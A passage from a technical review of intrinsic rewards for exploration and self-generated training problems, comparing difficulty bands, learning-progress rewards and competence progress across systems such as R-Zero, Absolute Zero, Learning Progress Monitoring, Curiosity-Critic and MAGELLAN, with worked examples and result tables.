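where β is a setting of the training method. So a success rate near 0.5 guarantees that there is something to learn. The bound is less informative at the extremes. It is zero for an agent that always fails, although such an agent may have the most to learn. The guarantee also requires that the agent's own answers make the difference between success and failure. If chance decides, p can be 0.5 when there is nothing to learn at all.

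Researchers have used goals of intermediate difficulty for years, mostly with simulated agents. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) reviews several such systems. GoalGAN (2018) trained a neural network to generate goals that were neither too easy nor too hard. AMIGo trained a goal generator alongside the agent, so that increasingly hard goals would lead the agent towards a rare task reward.

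Pappalardo's own system, ULEE, measures a goal's difficulty by the agent's success rate after practice. The agent gets a series of episodes to work out what the goal is and how to reach it, and only the last few count towards its success rate. One policy searches the environment for hard goals. A second network predicts how hard each one will be, since measuring difficulty directly would take too many episodes. The system then picks at random among the goals whose predicted difficulty is between two bounds. In simulated grid worlds, agents trained this way explored and adapted to new goals better than agents trained from scratch or with other ways of choosing goals.

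Measuring difficulty after practice removes goals that only look hard at first, but not goals that depend on luck, because practice doesn't change their success rate.

### Language models that set their own problems

Reinforcement learning can improve a language model's reasoning, but it requires many problems whose answers a computer can check, and having people write them is slow and expensive. Several research groups have therefore had models write the problems too. A problem-setter proposes a problem, a solver attempts it several times, and the problem-setter's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds.

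Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use a single model in both roles. The problems concern short Python programs. The solver has to work out a program's output, an input that would produce a given output, or the program itself from examples. Running the program provides the answer key. The problem-setter's reward is

**reward = 0 if p is 0 or 1, and 1 − p otherwise**

Zhao and colleagues present this as a reward for moderate difficulty, but it is highest for problems that the solver almost never solves.

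R-Zero has no program to run, because its problems are mathematical questions in ordinary language. It starts with two copies of one model, a problem-setter and a solver. The solver answers each question ten times, and the system treats the most common answer as correct. So p here is only the share of answers that agree with the majority, and the reward is

**reward = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|**

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The problem-setter then writes 8,000 questions, and the solver trains on those for which between three and seven of its ten answers agreed with the majority.

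The three formulas give quite different incentives:

| p | p(1 − p) | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Both systems improved their models. In Absolute Zero, a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score across coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best earlier model in the comparison, which was trained on human-curated problems. The Absolute Zero model's mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although the system trained it only on code.

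Huang and colleagues tested R-Zero on four models, and also trained each solver on questions from a problem-setter that had received no training of its own. The average scores on seven mathematics tests were:

| Model | Before training | Untrained problem-setter | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.57 | 45.01 | 49.93 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.64 | 52.10 | 53.72 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.64 | 27.51 | 29.32 |
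| OctoThinker-8B | 36.41 | 36.98 | 38.52 |

Training the problem-setter accounts for about two-thirds of the gain or more in three of the models, but only about a third in Qwen3-8B.

The band reward may have contributed less in Absolute Zero. *CompassPlay* (2026) repeated the training on a similar model, with and without the problem-setter's reward. The coding average rose from 46.6 to 56.9 with the reward and to 55.0 without it. The mathematics average rose from 40.5 to 47.7 with the reward and to 48.0 without it. The version without the reward ran only once, so small differences mean little, but most of the improvement evidently came from solving problems, regardless of the problem-setter's reward. Wingard found a similar pattern in a much smaller attempt, described in *reproducing absolute zero*. The solver's accuracy on held-out problems rose by about ten percentage points over the run,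 even though the problem-setter's reward stayed low until step 180 because the model kept making formatting errors.

*CompassPlay* suggests that the effect is weak because two problems with the same success rate can exercise different skills. Its alternative estimates how training on a problem would change the solver, and rewards changes in the direction that would help on 32 reference mathematics problems. This raised the averages to 58.4 for coding and 50.4 for mathematics. The alternative is closer to a reward for progress than for difficulty.

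### What happened to R-Zero's answers

R-Zero trains on answers it produced itself, so Huang and colleagues checked how many of them were right. They took 200 questions after each of the first three rounds and treated the answers of a stronger model, GPT-4o, as correct. R-Zero's majority answer was right for 79% of the questions after the first round, 69% after the second and 63% after the third. The questions were also getting harder, as intended. The first-round solver answered 59% of the first set correctly but only 47% of the third.

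The improvement didn't last in a longer run. The mathematics average of the 4-billion-parameter model fell from about 49 after the third round to 46.5 after the fourth, and smaller models peaked sooner. Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong answers are the main cause, because the smallest model began to decline when about 71% of its answers were still right, whereas the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until only 49% were. (These two figures come from a separate check with Gemini as the judge.) The researchers suspect that a model training only on its own output also loses variety and amplifies its biases.

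Later systems have kept the middle band of difficulty but changed other parts of the method. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives the problem-setter up to five example questions to keep it from drifting, and trains the solver on questions of moderate uncertainty.

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) replaces the majority vote with a judge, a third model that scores each answer from 0 to 1. The solver trains on the tasks whose scores have the largest standard deviation. If every score were 0 or 1, the standard deviation would be √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of 1s, so this method also favors the middle band but can handle answers that are neither fully right nor fully wrong. In their comparison, R-Zero and another earlier system started getting worse after two rounds, while J-Zero kept improving for at least ten. Chu and colleagues attribute this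 mainly to training the judge along with the other two models. So the band may be less of a problem than the quality of the answers the solver trains on.

### Other ways to score one half

A success rate of 0.5 can come from chance as well as from difficulty. A solver that has to predict a coin toss, for example, will be right half the time however much it practises, so the problem gets the maximum reward under p(1 − p).

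Zhao and colleagues guard against this by running every program twice and discarding it if the outputs differ. By itself, this check misses half of all programs that print the result of a fair coin toss, because two tosses agree half the time. More runs would catch more of them but take more computation. No number of runs would catch a program that scrambles its input through a long series of fixed calculations and then prints a 0 or a 1, because the same input always gives the same output. A solver that can't run the program may still do no better than guessing.

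R-Zero can also reward a question for being ambiguous. If asked how many months have 28 days, a solver might answer "one" five times and "twelve" five times. R-Zero would give this question the maximum reward and keep it for training. Huang and colleagues intend the filter to remove ambiguous questions, since very low agreement among answers is often a sign of ambiguity, but this question's 50% agreement is in the middle of the permitted range.

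Wrong answer keys are worse, because training on them can look like learning. Suppose six of the solver's ten answers make the same mistake. R-Zero treats the mistake as correct, gives the problem-setter a reward of 0.8 before any penalty, and trains the solver to repeat it. The solver's agreement with the key then rises towards 100% and the question leaves the band, just as it would if the solver had learned to answer it correctly. R-Zero's reward makes such errors more likely, because it is highest when half the solver's answers contradict the key.

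Finally, a question can have a clear, correct answer that the solver has no way to find. If the question is whether a statement is true, the solver will guess and be right about half the time. A reward based on a middle band of success rates can't distinguish this question from one the solver is halfway to mastering.

### Why designers still use bands

One reason to reward a problem-setter for problems of middling difficulty, rather than for the solver's measured improvement, is that difficulty takes less computation to measure. The solver already has to attempt each problem several times during training, and counting the successes adds almost no computation. Measuring improvement can require a separate training run for each group of problems.

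A band also needs no record of past performance. It can score a newly written problem after one set of attempts, whereas a reward for improvement needs a second measurement. This is particularly useful when the problem-setter writes thousands of new problems every round and the solver may never see most of them again.

Difficulty bands have better support as a filter on training tasks than as a reward. When Huang and colleagues removed R-Zero's filter, the average score fell from 49.07 to 47.35 on mathematics tests and from 31.15 to 26.69 on general reasoning tests. They say the filter removes badly posed questions as well as adjusting the difficulty.

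A filter is also harder to exploit than a reward. If 40 of 8,000 questions are coin tosses, a filter may let all 40 through, and the solver wastes some practice on them. If the band sets the problem-setter's reward, those 40 questions score highest, and training makes the problem-setter write more like them. The danger remains with a filter if the problem-setter is still rewarded when the solver fails, as in ULEE and J-Zero, which reward their goal-searchers and problem-setters for difficulty and use the middle band only to choose what the learner trains on. *CompassPlay* considers only problems that the solver gets right on some attempts and wrong on others, but among those it rewards the problem-setter for something other than difficulty.

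## Rewarding learning progress in a world model

A difficulty band measures how well the agent is doing now and assumes that learning goes along with it. To measure the learning itself, the agent needs two readings of its error, one earlier and one later:

**intrinsic reward = earlier error − later error**

In the corridor with four doors, the reward for visiting a room is its average error before the visit minus its average error after. The first visit to the rule room lowers the error from 2 bits to 1.8, so the agent earns 0.2. The second visit earns 0.18 and the third 0.162. The error stays at 0 bits in the blank room and 3 in the noise room, so neither earns anything on average, and the designer didn't have to choose thresholds to exclude them. Learning the rule room earns 2 bits in total, and learning the locked room earns another 2 once it is open. A far-sighted agent therefore gains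 from opening the lock, whereas rewarding prediction error gave it a reason to keep the lock shut.

These are exact averages, which a real agent can't observe. It has to estimate them from single observations, and the estimates can go wrong in ways that aren't obvious from the formula.

### Schmidhuber's second reward

Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, wanted to stop agents from wasting training time on parts of the world that they already predicted well or where their predictions were unlikely to improve. His first reward, the prediction error, did not discourage agents from training where improvement was unlikely.

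Later papers usually describe his second reward in a simplified form. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, for example, gives it as the improvement in the model's prediction of an observation once the model has trained on that same observation. This form has a flaw. Suppose the model predicts a number m, the outcome is y, and training moves the prediction a fraction α of the way towards y. The error was |y − m| and is now (1 − α) × |y − m|, so

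**reward = α × |y − m|**

which is just the prediction error scaled down. If y came from a random number generator, the agent would earn a reward anyway, because the model does better on an observation it has just trained on. It would do no better on the next one.

Schmidhuber's own system had an extra network that avoids this problem. The confidence network predicts the size of the world model's error in a given situation. At each step, the world model makes a prediction and trains on the outcome, and the confidence network trains on the size of the error. The reward is the confidence network's estimate before this training minus its estimate for the same situation afterwards. If training moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards the latest error, the reward comes to

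**reward = α × (expected error − latest error)**

In a random place, the latest error is sometimes above the expected error and sometimes below it, so the rewards cancel out over time. The agent earns a positive reward in a learnable place because its errors there are repeatedly lower than expected.

Schmidhuber reports a test in a simulated world with 100 states, where some reactions were random and others were fixed. The error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times as fast as with random exploration. He also suggests rewarding the expected change in the world model's output instead of the change in its error. Random outcomes push the output in different directions, so the expected change from them is close to zero.

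In a later review, *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, Schmidhuber stated the general rule that the old and new models must be tested on the same data, ideally the agent's entire history of observations. But that test takes longer as the history grows, so the systems he and others had built used only part of it.

### Progress within a region

A simpler way to get two measurements of the error is to keep a list of errors and compare the latest ones with earlier ones. But with a single list for the whole environment, walking from the noise room to the blank room would falsely look like rapid learning, because the error drops from 3 bits to 0. An agent rewarded for drops in error but not penalized for rises could earn 3 bits on every round trip.

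Intelligent adaptive curiosity, a 2000s system for robots, compares prediction errors only within the same region of experience. The robot finds these regions itself in five steps.

1. It stores each situation as a list of numbers from its sensors and motors, together with what happened next.
2. All its experience starts out as one region. When a region contains too many examples, the robot cuts it in two at some value of one of those numbers, choosing the cut that leaves the least variation within each part.
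3. Each region has its own prediction model and its own list of past errors. When a region splits, both parts inherit its list.
4. Progress in a region is the fall in the average error between 15 predictions ago and now. The robot typically averages about 25 errors at each end, so that one lucky prediction makes little difference.
5. The robot usually picks the action that it expects to bring the most progress, and occasionally picks one at random.

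Separate models help keep training in one region from spoiling predictions in another. The averages also let the designer use a model that memorises each example immediately. With the simplified 1991 reward, α would be 1 for such a model, so the reward would equal the whole error, including the noise.

The result depends on where the robot draws the boundaries between regions. If the rule room and the noise room fell into the same region, the robot would credit the noise room with progress that came entirely from the rule room. It would have no reason to prefer either room until the region split.

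### Keeping an old copy of the model

An agent can measure learning progress without regions if it keeps an old copy of its world model. It tests both models on the same new observation before either has trained on it, and the reward is the old model's error minus the current model's error. An observation that happens to be hard to predict raises both errors, so the subtraction cancels most of this noise.

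*Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents* (2023) describes two versions that differ in how they choose the old model. In δ-progress, the old model is the model from δ steps ago. In γ-progress, the old model's weights are a running average of its previous weights and the current model's weights, so it trails behind the current model. γ-progress needs only one extra copy of the model, whereas using the model from exactly δ steps ago at every step requires storing all the models in between.

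If δ is 5 and the agent stays in the rule room, then on the sixth visit the older model's error is 2 bits and the newer model's is 1.18, so the agent earns a reward of 0.82. It earns nothing on the first visit because neither model has trained there yet. Every new place therefore looks slightly worse than it is, and an agent that judged places by a single visit would never stay in any of them.

*Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (2020) argues for γ-progress because it should make the agent gather data in proportion to how learnable each thing is, though the paper offers this as an intuition, without a formal proof. It also notes that the estimate gets worse when the agent has few samples of a thing. This is a serious limitation for exploration, which is supposed to deal with things the agent has seldom seen.

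Large sequence models might make the comparison faster, because they can learn from the observations in their input without any change to their weights. The agent could compare the model's predictions of later observations with and without a particular earlier one in the input. But *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* proves that, in general, this is a biased measure of learning. For example, seeing where a ball is now helps to predict where it will be a moment later, even if the model has learned nothing new about how balls move. The bias disappears when each outcome depends only on the action and on fixed facts about the environment, as when a scientist chooses among separate experiments. The paper shows that the reward then approaches the true information gain over a long sequence.

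### Learning Progress Monitoring

Learning Progress Monitoring (Hou et al., ICLR 2026) replaces the old copy of the world model with a smaller network that predicts how large the old model's error would have been.

The method uses two networks. The dynamics model is the agent's world model, and the error model predicts the error of the dynamics model's previous version. Hou and colleagues measure error as the logarithm of the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual observations.

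1. The agent acts, sees the result and calculates the dynamics model's error.
2. It stores the observation in one memory and the error in another. The second memory is a queue of fixed length, which drops its oldest entry when a new one arrives.
3. The intrinsic reward is the error model's prediction minus the error from step 1. Until the queue is full, the reward is zero.
4. The agent adds any task reward and updates its policy.
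5. After every N steps, both networks train. The dynamics model trains on the stored observations and the error model trains on the queue. All the errors in the queue date from before this update, so the error model is always at least one version behind.

The agent gets a positive reward when the new dynamics model predicts more accurately than the old one usually did in that kind of situation. Apart from its scale, this reward is Schmidhuber's expected error minus the latest error.

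With logarithms, equal proportional improvements earn equal rewards. A fall in the squared error from 0.10 to 0.08 earns 0.22 (using natural logarithms), and so does a fall from 0.010 to 0.008. Small, late improvements therefore still earn a noticeable reward, but the reward can also fail to fade. If the rule room's figures were squared errors, each visit would cut the error by 10% and earn 0.105, however little error remained. Real networks eventually stop improving, which ends the reward.

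The error model predicts an average error, which doesn't include the noise in the current observation as a saved copy's error would. In a noisy place, the reward therefore varies around zero more than it would with a saved copy. Hou and colleagues still consider the average essential. They prove that comparing with a single earlier model can give a negative reward even when the agent has gained information.

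They also prove a theorem that relates the reward to information gain:

**reward ≥ information gain / c**

where c is a positive constant. From this they conclude that a larger reward corresponds to a larger gain. But the inequality only says that the gain is at most c times the reward. A small reward therefore guarantees a small gain, while a large reward guarantees nothing. Let c be 1, and suppose that one room gives a reward of 5 and a gain of 1, and another gives a reward of 2 and a gain of 2. Both rooms satisfy the theorem, and the agent would prefer the room where it learns less.

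The theorem also shows that, under certain conditions, the reward is zero exactly when the gain is zero. This is the more useful result, because such a reward would keep the agent away from noise. However, the reward in the theorem isn't quite the one the agent calculates. The theorem averages the error over all the models the agent considered possible before it saw the data, whereas the error model averages the recent errors of the models the agent actually used. Unlike the theorem's reward, which can't be negative, the agent's reward is negative whenever an observation turns out worse than expected. The evidence for the method is therefore mostly experimental.

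### Results with and without noise

Hou and colleagues first repeated the handwritten-digit test, in which some images are followed by a predictable image and others by a random one. The progress reward fell to zero for both kinds after about 150 training steps. The reward for the aleatoric mapping agent, which subtracts predicted noise from the prediction error, took about 400 steps to reach zero and differed between the two kinds until then.

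The next test used a simulated three-dimensional maze with three rooms and 2,176 places to visit, which the agent explored through a camera with no task reward. In one version, a wall in the middle room displayed random pixels. In another, the agent saw a random photograph whenever it stood idle. The progress agent visited the most places in both noisy versions, averaging 1,434 and 1,340 over ten runs. Without noise, the best agent averaged 1,276 places. It received a bonus for reaching places far from those it had already visited in that episode. The progress agent averaged 1,347.6 places across the three versions, which implies about 1,269 without noise, nearly as many as the best agent.

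The differences were larger in Mountain Car. The researchers divided the possible combinations of the car's position and speed into 100 bins and counted how many each agent reached. In the noisy version, the agent could take an extra action that froze the car and showed it random numbers. The averages over five runs, with their spreads, were:

| Reward | Bins reached without noise (%) | Bins reached with noise (%) |
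|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5 ± 9.1 | 67.0 ± 14.6 |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2 ± 2.0 | 61.0 ± 5.0 |
| Intrinsic curiosity module | 90.9 ± 5.1 | 12.8 ± 3.2 |
| Episodic bonus with a learned metric | 89.2 ± 3.4 | 32.5 ± 11.3 |
| Episodic bonus for distance | 82.2 ± 13.6 | 53.5 ± 10.5 |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 ± 14.5 | 28.0 ± 10.1 |
| Aleatoric mapping agent | 33.0 ± 12.3 | 13.2 ± 4.6 |

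Without noise, four of the six alternatives did better than the progress reward, so the results in the table don't support choosing it for such an environment. With noise, the progress reward had the highest average, but its lead of 6 points over disagreement is less than half its own spread, and five runs are too few to show which is better. The progress reward may still be preferable because disagreement needs several world models and so takes more computation.

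The Atari tests covered three games, Space Invaders, Ms. Pac-Man and Up'n Down, each with and without noise, an idle action that replaced the screen with a random photograph. The progress reward scored highest in four of the six settings. Noise reduced its score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and made almost no difference in Ms. Pac-Man. An episodic bonus scored highest in Space Invaders without noise, but its score fell to zero with noise. Hou and colleagues plot standard deviations over 128 random seeds but don't list the scores, so it's hard to judge how large the leads are.

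In a small grid world with deadly lava, the progress reward only matched the intrinsic curiosity module, though both did much better than the other methods. The evidence that the progress reward resists noise is fairly good, but the paper's Mountain Car results don't support its broader claim of superior performance in predictable environments.

### Curiosity-Critic

Training on one observation can improve or worsen predictions of many others, and none of the practical rewards above measures this directly. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) starts from a reward that does. After each training step, the reward is the total fall in error over every transition (a state, an action and what followed) the agent has experienced so far. Calculating this reward directly would mean testing the model on the whole history at every step, so a run ten times as long would take about a hundred times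 as much computation.

The sum becomes much simpler over a complete run. Consider a transition whose error was 2 when the agent first experienced it, then 1.5, 1.2 and 1 after three training steps. Its contribution to the total is

**(2 − 1.5) + (1.5 − 1.2) + (1.2 − 1) = 2 − 1 = 1**

because the errors in the middle cancel. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. The same cancellation happens for every transition, so the agent gets the same total if it receives one payment at the time of each transition, equal to the current error minus the error at the end of training. This is exact only if the agent values later rewards as much as earlier ones.

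The agent doesn't know the final error in advance. Bhaskara and Wang therefore substitute an estimate of the error that would remain after unlimited training, which they call the noise floor:

**intrinsic reward = current error − estimated noise floor**

For a fully predictable transition, the floor is zero, so the reward equals the whole current error. For pure noise, the current error approaches the floor and the reward approaches zero. If the model is too small to learn some pattern, the floor includes that error too, so the agent also stops earning reward for patterns that a larger model could learn.

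A small network called the critic estimates the floor of the world model's error. At each step, the world model predicts an observation and trains on it. The critic then trains on the error that the updated world model makes on that same observation. The reward is the world model's original error minus the critic's new estimate. Bhaskara and Wang expect the critic to learn faster than the world model because it predicts only the size of the error, not the observation itself.

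They tested the method on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell in the left half always showed the same pattern of 200 black and white pixels, while each cell in the right half showed a new random pattern on every visit. The agent started just inside the random half and took 35,000 steps. The score was the world model's average error on the left half, so lower is better. The results over five runs were:

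| Reward | Final error | Share of last 5,000 steps in the learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Error minus the true noise floor | 1.736 ± 0.063 | 95.3% |
| Curiosity-Critic, neural network | 1.858 ± 0.080 | 70.9% |
| Curiosity-Critic, separate average for each cell | 1.912 ± 0.070 | 32.0% |
| Random network distillation on the agent's position | 2.220 ± 0.109 | 52.8% |
| None (random movement) | 2.348 ± 0.377 | 42.6% |
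| One-step progress | 2.939 ± 0.398 | 32.2% |
| Visit count | 5.588 ± 0.794 | 58.7% |
| Random network distillation on the pixels | 6.842 ± 0.212 | 1.3% |
| Prediction error | 7.114 ± 0.147 | About 0% |

One-step progress, the simplified 1991 reward, measures how much the model's error falls on the observation it has just trained on. It did worse on average than random movement. Bhaskara and Wang explain that a single update can greatly reduce the error on any cell, including a random one, as the formula with α predicts.

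Curiosity-Critic did best among the methods that had to estimate the floor, and its neural version was also the fastest. The neural version's error fell below 3 after 13,400 steps, compared with 21,700 for random network distillation on the agent's position and 34,400 for one-step progress. Time spent in the learnable half doesn't explain the ranking. The agent whose critic kept a separate average for each cell spent no more time there than the one-step progress agent, yet its error was a third lower. The visit-count agent ended with more than twice the random agent's error, even though it spent more time in the learnable half. Bhaskara and Wang blame the time it wasted on noise, but that can't be the whole explanation.

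The grid also suits the method. A fully trained model predicts 0.5 for every random pixel, so each of the 200 pixels is off by exactly 0.5 and the total error is 7.07 on every visit. Noise that produces a constant error is about the easiest kind for a critic to learn, and the critic came within 5% of the right value after only 400 steps. Bhaskara and Wang acknowledge that they haven't tested the method in richer environments. Their comparison also omits Learning Progress Monitoring and rewards that need several world models.

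Where the agent is learning quickly, the helper network's predictions can also lag behind the actual error and distort the reward. Suppose the error in the rule room has fallen to 1.8 bits, but the helper network still predicts 1.9. Ignoring the logarithms, Learning Progress Monitoring subtracts the current error from the predicted error and gives a reward of 0.1, so a slow error model makes progress look larger. Curiosity-Critic subtracts in the opposite order, which gives −0.1. The grid-world agents counted negative rewards as zero, so a slow critic can hide progress completely.

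### The room that opens later

The locked room is a problem for all these methods. While the agent is still learning the rule, visits to the locked room bring no progress, so the agent learns to expect none. The fourteenth visit to the rule room opens the lock. The next visit there will earn only 0.046 bits, while a visit to the locked room would earn 0.2. But the agent still expects zero from the locked room, so if it always chooses the room with the highest expected progress, it will stay in the rule room forever, earning less and less.

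Occasional random choices help only slowly. Suppose the agent spends nine visits in ten in the rule room and chooses a room at random on the tenth. It then enters the locked room about once in 40 visits. On its first visit after the lock opens, it sees an error of 2 bits, as before. It sees the error fall to 1.8 bits only when it next enters that room, perhaps 40 visits later. If the agent averages the last 25 errors from the room to reduce the effect of luck, as in intelligent adaptive curiosity, this fall changes the average by only 0.008 bits, which hides the first sign that the room has become learnable.

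Curiosity-Critic's noise floor could lead the agent to enter the locked room, but at the wrong time. The derivation uses the final error as the floor, which is zero for the locked room if the agent eventually learns everything. With that floor, every visit to the locked room would earn 2 bits from the start, and the agent would get stuck there, just as it would with a reward for prediction error. The telescoping sum doesn't reveal this problem because it compares the errors of a completed run. During the run, the final error in the locked room still depends on whether the agent ever goes next door.

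In practice, the critic trains on the error just after an update. In the locked room that error is also 2 bits, so the reward is 2 − 2 = 0 and the agent leaves. Bhaskara and Wang point out that the method corrects noise estimates that are too low. If the critic underestimates the noise somewhere, the reward there stays high, the agent keeps coming back, and the extra visits raise the estimate. But if the estimate is too high, the agent stays away, so the critic gets no new data from which to learn that the lock has opened.

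An agent could overcome this if it learned to predict where progress will come from. Schmidhuber gives the example of an environment in which every red box contains a new, easily learnable pattern and every blue box contains noise. The agent can learn to open the next red box even though it has never looked inside it. In a building with many corridors like this one, an agent might learn that mastering a rule tends to open the room next door, but with only one lock, it has no earlier case to learn from.

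The other obvious remedy is to schedule return visits. If the agent makes two visits in a row to each of the other three rooms after every 24 visits to its favourite, it spends a fifth of its time on checks and discovers the open lock within about 30 visits, provided it can measure errors exactly. If the errors are noisy, each check has to be longer. Checking also takes more time as the number of rooms grows, and most of those rooms may never open.

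In Montezuma's Revenge, Hou and colleagues saw their reward fade as the agent ran out of things to learn, then jump after about 20 million steps when the agent reached a new part of the game. This shows that the reward responds to new places, but not that an agent would return to an old place that had become learnable in the meantime.

### Learning that the reward can't see

Sampling noise can hide slow learning even when the agent is in the right room. Suppose single errors in a room have a standard deviation of 1 bit, and the average error falls by 0.01 bits per visit. The agent compares the mean of n errors with the mean of the next n. Learning lowers the second mean by 0.01 × n bits, while chance alone typically produces a difference of √(2/n) bits. The drop from learning is not twice the chance difference until n is about 43, which requires 86 visits. If learning is ten times slower,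 the agent needs about 400 visits. An agent that decides sooner may well leave a room in which it was learning steadily.

An agent can also learn for a long time before its error falls. For example, a room's screen might show a random-looking sequence of 30 patterns and then repeat it. On the first 30 visits, even an agent with a perfect memory can't predict the next pattern. Once it recognises the repetition, its error drops almost to zero. The agent needed the first 30 visits to learn the sequence, but it got no reward for them. An agent that gave up after 20 visits would have had the same errors as in a room full of noise. A longer averaging window wouldn't help, because the error doesn't fall until the sequence repeats.

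Finally, progress depends on the learner as well as the room. If the designer halves the world model's learning rate, the agent at first earns roughly half as much reward per visit to a learnable room, although there is just as much to learn. Many designers also reduce the learning rate during training to make the final model more stable. As the rate approaches zero, the progress reward also approaches zero in every room, including those the agent has yet to learn.

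## Rewarding progress on skills

An agent can get better at predicting without becoming more capable. Suppose a robot arm drops every cup it tries to lift. Its world model soon predicts the drop exactly, so the agent has earned all the available reward for learning progress, but it still can't lift a cup. If the designer wants the agent to learn skills, the agent has to measure improvement in what it can do.

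### Success now minus success earlier

The agent makes this measurement separately for each goal, by comparing its success rates over two stretches of attempts:

**competence progress = recent success rate − earlier success rate**

If the arm lifted the cup in 4 of 20 earlier attempts and in 10 of the latest 20, its progress on that goal is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Progress is zero on a goal the agent always reaches or never reaches, and it averages zero on a goal that depends on a coin toss.

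Most systems use this number to choose which goal the agent practises next. The reward for individual actions stays simple, usually a point for reaching the goal. For choosing goals, designers often drop the sign:

**absolute progress = |recent success rate − earlier success rate|**

The reason is forgetting. Suppose the arm's success rate at lifting cups falls from 0.9 to 0.6 while it practises pouring. Its signed progress on lifting is −0.3, which ranks lifting below goals on which nothing is happening at all. The absolute progress is 0.3, so the agent goes back to lifting before it loses the skill. (Absolute progress is unsafe as a reward for the policy itself, which could then earn by forgetting and relearning.)

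### How many attempts a measurement takes

Success rates suffer from the same sampling noise as prediction errors. With n attempts in each window and a true success rate of p in both, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of a difference due to chance alone, is

**standard error = √(2p(1 − p)/n)**

With 20 attempts in each of two windows and a success rate near 0.5, the standard error of the difference between the windows' success rates is 0.16. If a difference has to be twice that size to count, the agent can't distinguish a gain below about 0.3 from chance. Detecting a gain of 0.1 takes about 200 attempts in each window.

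Taking the absolute value makes this worse, because chance differences no longer cancel out. With 20 attempts in each window, a goal decided by a coin toss shows an average absolute progress of about 0.13, although the agent is learning nothing. A goal on which the agent really improved by 0.1 shows about 0.15, and an impossible goal shows exactly 0. An agent that measures progress from so few attempts will therefore prefer goals with success rates near one half, much as if the designer had rewarded intermediate difficulty.

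Longer windows reduce noise but respond later to changes. If the arm's success rate rises quickly to 0.8 and stays there, an agent that compares its latest 200 attempts with the previous 200 will keep measuring progress for about 400 attempts after learning has stopped. Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, show that the expected error is smallest at an intermediate time scale. They estimate progress as the difference between a fast running average of the measured success rate and a slow running average of the fast one. This estimate uses all the past data but still lags behind the true rate of learning.

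### Grouping goals into regions

A robot that can reach for any point on a table has infinitely many goals, and it can't make 200 attempts at each. Robots of the 2010s got round this by dividing the space of goals into regions, much as intelligent adaptive curiosity divides situations, and measuring one success rate per region (reviewed in *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025). If a robot tries 50 points in a region four times each, it has made 200 attempts for that region. Gaven and colleagues credit this work with robots that learned complex skills such as tool use in a few dozen hours.

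A region's average can hide changes in performance on individual goals. If the robot improves from 0.2 to 0.6 on half of the goals in a region and declines from 0.6 to 0.2 on the other half, the average stays at 0.4 and even the absolute progress is zero. The method also assumes that practice in one region doesn't help in another. The robot can split the space directly only when a few numbers describe each goal, such as the coordinates of a point on a table. When goals are expressed in words, designers have usually grouped them by hand.

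### The Minecraft curriculum

When there are only a few goals, the agent can track its progress on each one. *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017) did this with five tasks in the video game Minecraft, ranging from finding a target in one room to finding it across four rooms separated by lava and walls. An agent that trained only on the last task made no progress. Choosing tasks automatically worked about as well as following a schedule the researchers wrote by hand.

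Kanitscheider and colleagues scaled the idea up to 107 goals in the same game. In each task, the agent had five minutes to obtain a named item and got one point for success. The items ranged from dirt, which lies on the surface, to diamonds, which require a long chain of tools and materials. The system spent 90% of its practice on roughly the 20% of goals with the most progress. It also gave extra weight to goals with low success rates, because the aim was to learn many items rather than perfect a few. An item counted as learned once the agent's success rate on it passed 5%.

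Several of the agents also received an exploration bonus for picking up listed items that they had not been asked for, which halved with each further copy of the same item. The results were:

| How the system chose goals | Items that earned the bonus | Items learned |
|---|---|---|
| At random | None | 17 |
| At random | All | 43 |
| At random | Those with a success rate below 10% | About 70 |
| By increases in success rate | Those with a success rate below 10% | 79, with repeated losses |
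| By absolute progress | Those with a success rate below 10% | 82 |

Choosing goals by progress accounts for only about 12 of the 65 items that separate the best agent from the worst. The bonus accounts for the rest. Limiting it to unlearned items mattered because the agent had been spending its time gathering easy ones. Each figure comes from a single run, which took 21 days on 32 graphics processors. Kanitscheider and colleagues say results varied little between runs, but they published the work as incomplete, without comparisons to other methods.

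The absolute form helps more than the difference between 79 and 82 suggests. The agent trained using only increases in success went through cycles. When it got better at finding saplings, the system sent it to the surface more often, which improved its success with other surface items and kept it there. Meanwhile, it almost completely forgot how to obtain underground items on request. It took 1,000 to 2,000 training steps before progress on those items turned positive again and the agent relearned them. With absolute progress, the system sends the agent back underground as soon as its success with underground items drops.

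Minecraft also has goals for which a difficulty band is misleading. Jungle planks, for example, exist only in jungles, so an agent that starts in a jungle 20% of the time can't exceed a 20% success rate however well it learns the task. Its progress still falls to zero once it has learned all it can.

### MAGELLAN

Gaven and colleagues wanted to measure progress across thousands of goals without grouping them by hand. Their agent is a small language model with 248 million parameters that acts in Little-Zoo, a text environment where it can pick up objects and grow plants and animals. A goal combines an instruction with a starting scene, and many combinations are impossible. For example, the agent can't grow a lion in a scene without water, because it first needs plants, which need water to grow.

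MAGELLAN predicts the agent's success rate on any goal, including goals it has never tried, in these steps:

1. After each attempt, the system stores the goal and the result in a list of recent attempts.
2. A second, separately trained version of the language model reads the text of a goal, and a small network turns its internal representation into a predicted success rate. Both train on the stored results.
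3. The system keeps older versions of this predictor.
4. The progress on a goal is the absolute difference between the current predictor's estimate and an older predictor's estimate.
5. The agent picks goals in proportion to their progress, except for a share of random picks that falls from 100% to 20% during training.

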